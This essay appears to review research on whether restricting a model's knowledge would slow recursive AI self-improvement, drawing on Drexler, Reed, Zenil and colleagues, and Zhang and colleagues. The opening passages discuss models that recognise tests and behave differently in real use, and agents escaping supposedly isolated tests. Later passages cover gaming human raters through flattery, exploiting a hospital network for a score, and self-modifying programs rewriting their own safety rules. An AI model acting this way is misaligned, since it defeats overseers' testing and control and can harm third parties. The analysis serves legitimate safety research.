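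In 2024 the evidence that models can tell when they are being tested was mostly anecdotal. During a search task, for example, Claude 3 Opus remarked that someone might have planted an odd sentence to see if it was paying attention. By 2026, according to *EvalDetectBench*, the system cards of recent frontier models regularly documented this awareness. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that it increases steadily with size in several families of open models. The paper also warns that a model may just be recognising a benchmark from its training data, which would make its awareness look more general than it is.

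Models are weaker at other kinds of self-knowledge. *AwarenessBench* (2026) tested 18 models and found that they tended to do worse than people at self-awareness and at judging their own thinking, and that some of these abilities did not improve in step with the rest. Talkie seems unable to identify when its training text ends. Futurism quotes a post by David Duvenaud, one of its developers, explaining that such models are "not smart enough yet" to work it out. This kind of ignorance probably won't last as models improve.

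A model can make safety tests misleading even if it cannot always tell them from real use. Suppose a hypothetical model recognises 90 percent of tests and mistakes 10 percent of real uses for tests. If it misbehaved whenever it thought the situation was real, developers would see misbehaviour in 10 percent of tests, but users would see it in 90 percent of real uses. Mistaking a real network for a simulated one is also dangerous, because the system then has less reason to be careful. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents in supposedly isolated tests had acted on real systems.

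Developers could more easily hide the details of particular tests than the fact that tests exist. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out research on how an AI system might deceive or sabotage, and Rathi and Radford suggest filtering out text about the traps that researchers set for models. These are narrow factual subjects, much like the biology that O'Brien and colleagues removed. Filtering such subjects looks feasible if the facts appear in few documents, the remaining text doesn't imply them, and the system can't look them up. A large technical field such as AI research would be harder to filter because much of it overlaps with ordinary programming and mathematics.

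Nobody has come close to removing knowledge of people, or of the system's own existence, from a general language model. A system without any model of people would have to learn from something other than human writing, such as equations, sensor readings or games. An assistant needs to know roughly what it is in order to do its job. Even if its developers never told it, an agent that reads its own files and error messages has evidence it could use to work this out.

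## Whether a limited model would stop self-improvement

Suppose developers managed to build a system that models only code, mathematics and test results. It could not plan to deceive its operators, because its model would not include them. But it might still be very good at AI research, which consists largely of work of this kind. A limit that prevents some harmful plans would therefore not necessarily slow recursive self-improvement.

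### AI research as an abstract domain

A program could do much of the work of improving a language model without representing what language is for. It changes the training code, trains a small model, measures how well that model predicts hidden text, and keeps the change if the score improves. It can treat the text only as strings of symbols.

Narrow programs were doing some of this work by 2017. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, cites searches from that year that found better network designs and better versions of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training. People had to define what the programs searched through, and Drexler expected fundamental new ideas to depend on people for some time. But the searches needed no model of people or of the physical world.

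AI research is also unusually well suited to practice in isolation. Understanding AI's newsletter essay *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* points out that a computer that wins at chess has won the real game, while one that designs a simulated rocket has solved a different and probably easier problem. AI research is like chess here, because a training run on a chip is a real training run. Small runs are an imperfect guide to large ones, and a shortage of chips may limit how many runs the program can try, but leaving people out of its model causes neither problem.

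A program that doesn't model people can still build a successor that does. The program measures only how well each version predicts text, but people wrote the text, so if version 7 predicts it better than version 6, version 7 probably represents people better too. If human raters score the answers, the program may find a change that raises the average score from 3.1 to 3.4 out of 5 by making the answers more flattering, without representing the raters or the flattery. Hubinger worried that a system restricted to technical subjects might design another that thinks about people. It could easily do so by accident, so developers would have to restrict the training of every generation separately.

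### What each omission would do

The table compares four subjects that developers might leave out, if they could. An entry is marked "argued" if it rests on reasoning, "measured" if an experiment supports it, and "unknown" if neither settles it.

| Omitted subject | Effect on the loop | Effect on harmful planning | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Small (measured for a few narrow research tasks, argued for the rest) | Prevents plans to deceive or manipulate, but not accidents (argued) | High for assistants, low for mathematics (argued) |
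| The physical world | Small for software, larger for chips (argued) | Prevents plans that need physical steps (argued) | Rules out robotics and most engineering (argued) |
| The machine itself | Small if it merely can't recognise itself (argued); unknown if it lacks facts about how it works | Prevents plans to avoid being switched off (argued) | Unknown |
| AI research | Takes this system out of the loop, but not people or other systems (argued) | Prevents plans to build a more dangerous system, but few others (argued) | Low for most customers, high for the developer (argued); effect on ordinary programming unknown |

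The entries on harmful planning all rely on argument rather than experiment. Tice and colleagues ran the closest experiment. They filtered out talk about AI, but tested only how models chose between ready-made actions, not whether they could devise harmful plans.

A system that models neither people nor the physical world may still model computers in great detail. Breaking into a network mostly involves working with code, and a program can often check whether an attack has worked. If exploiting a flaw in a hospital's network would raise its test score, such a system could do so without modeling the patients. For a system that does AI research, break-ins like this may be the most important harm that leaving out people and the physical world fails to prevent.

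### Many bounded services, one loop

Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services" as an alternative to the familiar picture of runaway improvement, in which a single machine rewrites itself. The services form a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part. Some of these systems develop new services. The collection has general ability, even if no single system does.

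He argues that such a collection could improve recursively, because if AI can gradually automate every human task, it can also automate the parts of AI research that people still do. Devising a training algorithm, building a benchmark and designing a chip are loosely connected jobs, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. No system has to modify itself, either. Human experts learn while they work, but AI developers can separate learning from work. One system trains another, the developers test the result and release a fixed version, and a later version eventually replaces it.

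Suppose that one service proposes changes to a model, another writes the code, a third runs the training and a fourth analyses the results, and that the whole cycle takes 28 days. If each cycle produces upgrades that cut every service's time by a fifth, the next cycles take 22.4 days, 17.9 days and so on. In theory, infinitely many cycles fit into 140 days, as in the speed explosion that Hutter discussed. Real training runs would stop the times from shrinking long before that. But the calculation is the same whether or not any service has information about the loop it belongs to. Drexler thought the pace of AI development might have "no obvious limits", although he expected people to control it readily.

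Bounded services may well be safer than one self-modifying machine. Developers can test each fixed version before releasing it, control what information it receives, and have independently built services criticise one another's work. Drexler also argues that optimising a component for its task discourages it from spending computation on anything else, so that it "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". But that depends on the task, since a service optimised for profit could find uses for a great deal of knowledge about its customers.

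He also points out that in the usual takeover story, a machine becomes good at AI development before it becomes good at modelling the world and planning to seize control. Developers could therefore use a system for AI development before it had those other abilities. This is more reassuring about the individual systems than about the self-improvement loop, because an intelligence explosion could be well under way while every system in it still had a very limited model of people.

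Drexler mostly limits what a system does rather than what it knows. He says that a translation service would benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but can still be safe because each job is short and ends when the translation is finished. If he is right, developers could get much of the safety they want from abstraction without limiting what the system knows. But a translator that understands people could learn to manipulate them if its training happened to reward that. Ignorance of people would at least rule out deliberate manipulation.

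He conceded that there is "no bright line" between safe services and dangerous agents. Services that can build any AI system can build a dangerous one, and he expected somebody to build one unless others prevented it. Even if every service behaved perfectly, people would still have to decide what to do with new systems as fast as the loop produced them.

### Whether narrowness is a brake

Some writers think that an isolated system would run out of useful things to learn from. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but denies that this would rapidly produce a system superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

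Reed argues that AI systems become good at what they practise, and that companies lack the data to practise most things. Coding is an exception because the text on the internet is the work itself, while for most other jobs the text only describes the work or gives advice about it. He compares learning from such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Learning more efficiently wouldn't help if the data don't exist. He cites Mechanize, a company that makes training tasks, as evidence that skills don't spread easily. An engineer there typically spends a week correcting one observed failure in a leading model.

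Simulation could supply some of the missing practice. OpenAI trained a robot hand on simulated Rubik's cubes, and it could then solve a real one, with some caveats. But Understanding AI argues that simulation gets much harder as tasks become more complicated. By 2021, Waymo's self-driving software had covered 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation, yet when the essay appeared its cars still had trouble following a police officer's directions. Simulating the officer well requires simulating how he thinks. Similarly, engineers who know enough to simulate sloshing fuel in a rocket probably know enough to design for it. Reed adds that some information, such as which new product customers will prefer, doesn't exist until they choose.

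These are good reasons to expect uneven abilities, but they don't show that the loop would stop. Reed exempts coding from his argument, and much of AI research is coding. A system could improve quickly at AI research while remaining a poor negotiator or company director. Its other skills would improve more slowly, and how much more slowly would depend on how long practice takes. A thousand attempts, one after another, take less than three hours if each lasts ten seconds, and 500 years if each lasts six months. Many copies can practise at once, but then they can't learn from one another's results before starting.

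Reed's argument is also about a system cut off from the economy, whereas the leading companies sell their models widely and can learn from how customers use them. The argument applies much better to a system whose developers have kept it from modeling people and the physical world. That system might become extremely good at mathematics and code while remaining ignorant of almost everything else.

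The main reply to Reed is that success on tasks a program can check may transfer to tasks it can't. Practice at proofs and code might teach a system to break problems into steps and notice its own mistakes, which would also help with a legal case. According to Reed, when Dwarkesh Patel presses Amodei in an interview on whether reinforcement learning will generalise, Amodei compares it to training on a wide range of text, which gave language models abilities in many subjects. Reed finds the analogy weak because companies had been using reinforcement learning heavily for over a year without, in his view, giving compelling evidence of broad transfer, though he admits he may be wrong. Epoch AI's finding that progress accelerated on measures concentrated in mathematics and programming fits his view, but it is little evidence about subjects those measures leave out.

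The loop might also find a better way of learning, so that later systems would need less practice at each new job. Reed doubts that a laboratory could recognise such a method without varied real problems to try it on. But a laboratory could hold back existing data from many fields and see which method learns each field fastest. This would be a fair test for fields with good records, but it would show little about jobs like negotiation, where few people write down what they did at each step.

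### Tests that the system does not control

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, make a more general argument that self-improvement needs independent validation. Suppose an old model produces outputs with probabilities Q, and a successor with probabilities R learns only to predict those outputs. Its average error is

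H(Q) + D(Q, R)

The successor can't change H(Q), the unpredictability of the old model's outputs. D(Q, R) measures how far the successor differs from the old model and is zero only when they are the same, so the best possible successor by this standard is a copy of the old model.

With a limited number of samples, the results can be worse than a copy because rare outputs disappear by chance. In a simple case where each generation reproduces the frequencies in N samples from the previous one, the chance that two random outputs differ falls on average by 1/N of its value per generation. With 1,000 samples per generation, about 37 percent of this diversity is left after 1,000 generations.

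Zenil and colleagues also ran an experiment with 48 hidden rules that each generated a sequence of zeros and ones. A program saw the first eight digits, then revised its guess about the rule over 14 rounds, adding a digit to its evidence each time.

| Source of the added digits | Accuracy on a 64-digit continuation | Rules recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own current guess | 53.8% | 2.1% |
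| The true digit at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| The true digit where the program was least certain | 100% | 100% |

Random guessing would score about 50 percent. The program's guesses were always consistent with the digits it had accepted, so consistency didn't show whether it was improving. The failure in the top row is hardly surprising, since the program received no new information. The experiment is useful for illustrating the argument, but it doesn't test how AI companies train models.

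Zenil and colleagues count proof checkers, the rules of Go and the measured speed of a program as independent tests, so the outside check doesn't have to come from people or the physical world. A system that models only code and mathematics could use all of these. Their argument is therefore a reason to expect self-improvement to stall when a system has no independent tests, not whenever its model is narrow.

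The outside influence doesn't have to stay large either. In another of their calculations, each generation corrects some fraction of the remaining error. If the fractions are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, 10 percent of the original error remains after nine generations, and the rest gradually disappears. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. So a loop could continue with less and less outside correction, provided the correction didn't shrink too quickly.

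Keeping the tests independent is harder when they have to improve along with the system. A model that passes every existing test needs new ones, and if it writes them itself, its scores can rise without any gain in ability. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. Suppose a model passes 60 percent of such tests and half of those solutions are good. If its successor passes 90 percent but only a third of those solutions are good, the score has risen by half, but each model has produced good solutions for only 30 percent of the tests.

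Using another model as the judge may not solve this. Zenil and colleagues compared 26 versions of language models on artificial sequences of digits and found that models from the same family tended to make more similar errors than models from different families. This finding, which they call exploratory, suggests that a laboratory whose models grade one another could miss mistakes they all make.

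### Whether the loop needs a system that models itself

Byrnes hoped that an oracle with no concept of itself would be safe. If lasting self-improvement required self-knowledge, leaving out that concept might also prevent runaway self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues argue for something close to this, starting from von Neumann's work on machines that build machines. Von Neumann thought that a machine had to exceed some level of complexity to build its equal or better, and that machines below that level could only build simpler ones. His self-reproducing machine carried a description of itself, which it used as building instructions and copied into the new machine.

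Programs can do something similar. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, every computable rule f that always turns one program into another has some program e that behaves exactly like f(e). Zhang and colleagues use this to construct a program that simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, scores the result and produces a modified version of itself. They also prove that a finite, self-contained program that can direct changes to every part of itself must contain a description of itself and a means of reading it. They conjecture that only a system with this structure can sustain recursive self-modification without human intervention.

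The proof is about self-contained programs, but AI research doesn't have to be self-contained. One system can read another's training code, improve it and train a successor without representing itself. Byrnes's oracle, for example, could suggest the improvements. Even if the self-improving unit is the whole company, which has a description of itself in its code and records, no individual system needs to contain that description.

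Zhang and colleagues say the available evidence doesn't establish that current language models meet their condition. For example, a model's parameters far outnumber the words it can read at once. Yet METR's investigation suggests that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research considerably. This shows that AI can contribute a great deal without complete self-knowledge, though it doesn't refute the conjecture, because people still direct that research. Engineers have also improved language models for years while understanding few of the models' parameters.

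Meeting the condition wouldn't guarantee improvement either. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement, so Zhang and colleagues' program judges changes only by a simulation of limited length. Their work does support a narrower warning. A program that can rewrite all of itself can rewrite any safety rule stored inside it, so they conclude that safeguards must be kept where the program can't change them.

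Leaving out how the system works would affect the self-improvement loop more directly than leaving out its identity. A system that doesn't know how language models learn is unlikely to find a better way to train them. But the same facts apply to other language models, so removing them would mean removing much of AI research.

### What a developer gives up

Drexler expected developers to give up little by making systems safe. He argued that customers want a task done, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that a collection of services could do whatever a self-directed agent could. He reasoned from the structure of the tasks and gave no figures. His translation example also suggests that restricting a system's knowledge would reduce its usefulness much more than restricting its task would, since a translator benefits from knowing about almost everything.

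The leading companies have not limited their models in this way. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI divide research into pieces, much as Drexler described, but they give the pieces to general models. A company with a general model doesn't need to build a separate system for every job, and training on human writing helps the model work out what a vague request means. A rival whose model did not represent people would lose the market for assistants, and some of its money for chips. If Reed is right about practice, the rival would also miss what other companies learn from their customers, and could fall further behind.

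A company could avoid most of these losses by using a limited model only for its own research and selling a general one. But the limited model would probably help researchers less. If it made research 10 percent slower, and a competitor's models doubled in some measure of ability every year, after five years the competitor's models would reach 32 times their starting level and the company's about 23 times.

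A company that left AI research out of its model would lose a tool that its rivals use to build their next models. Most customers would hardly notice, because they want help with contracts or spreadsheets. A rule that applied to every developer would remove the company's disadvantage. Inspectors would have to examine the models that companies keep for themselves, since a company could sell a version with no knowledge of AI research while using another to build its next model.
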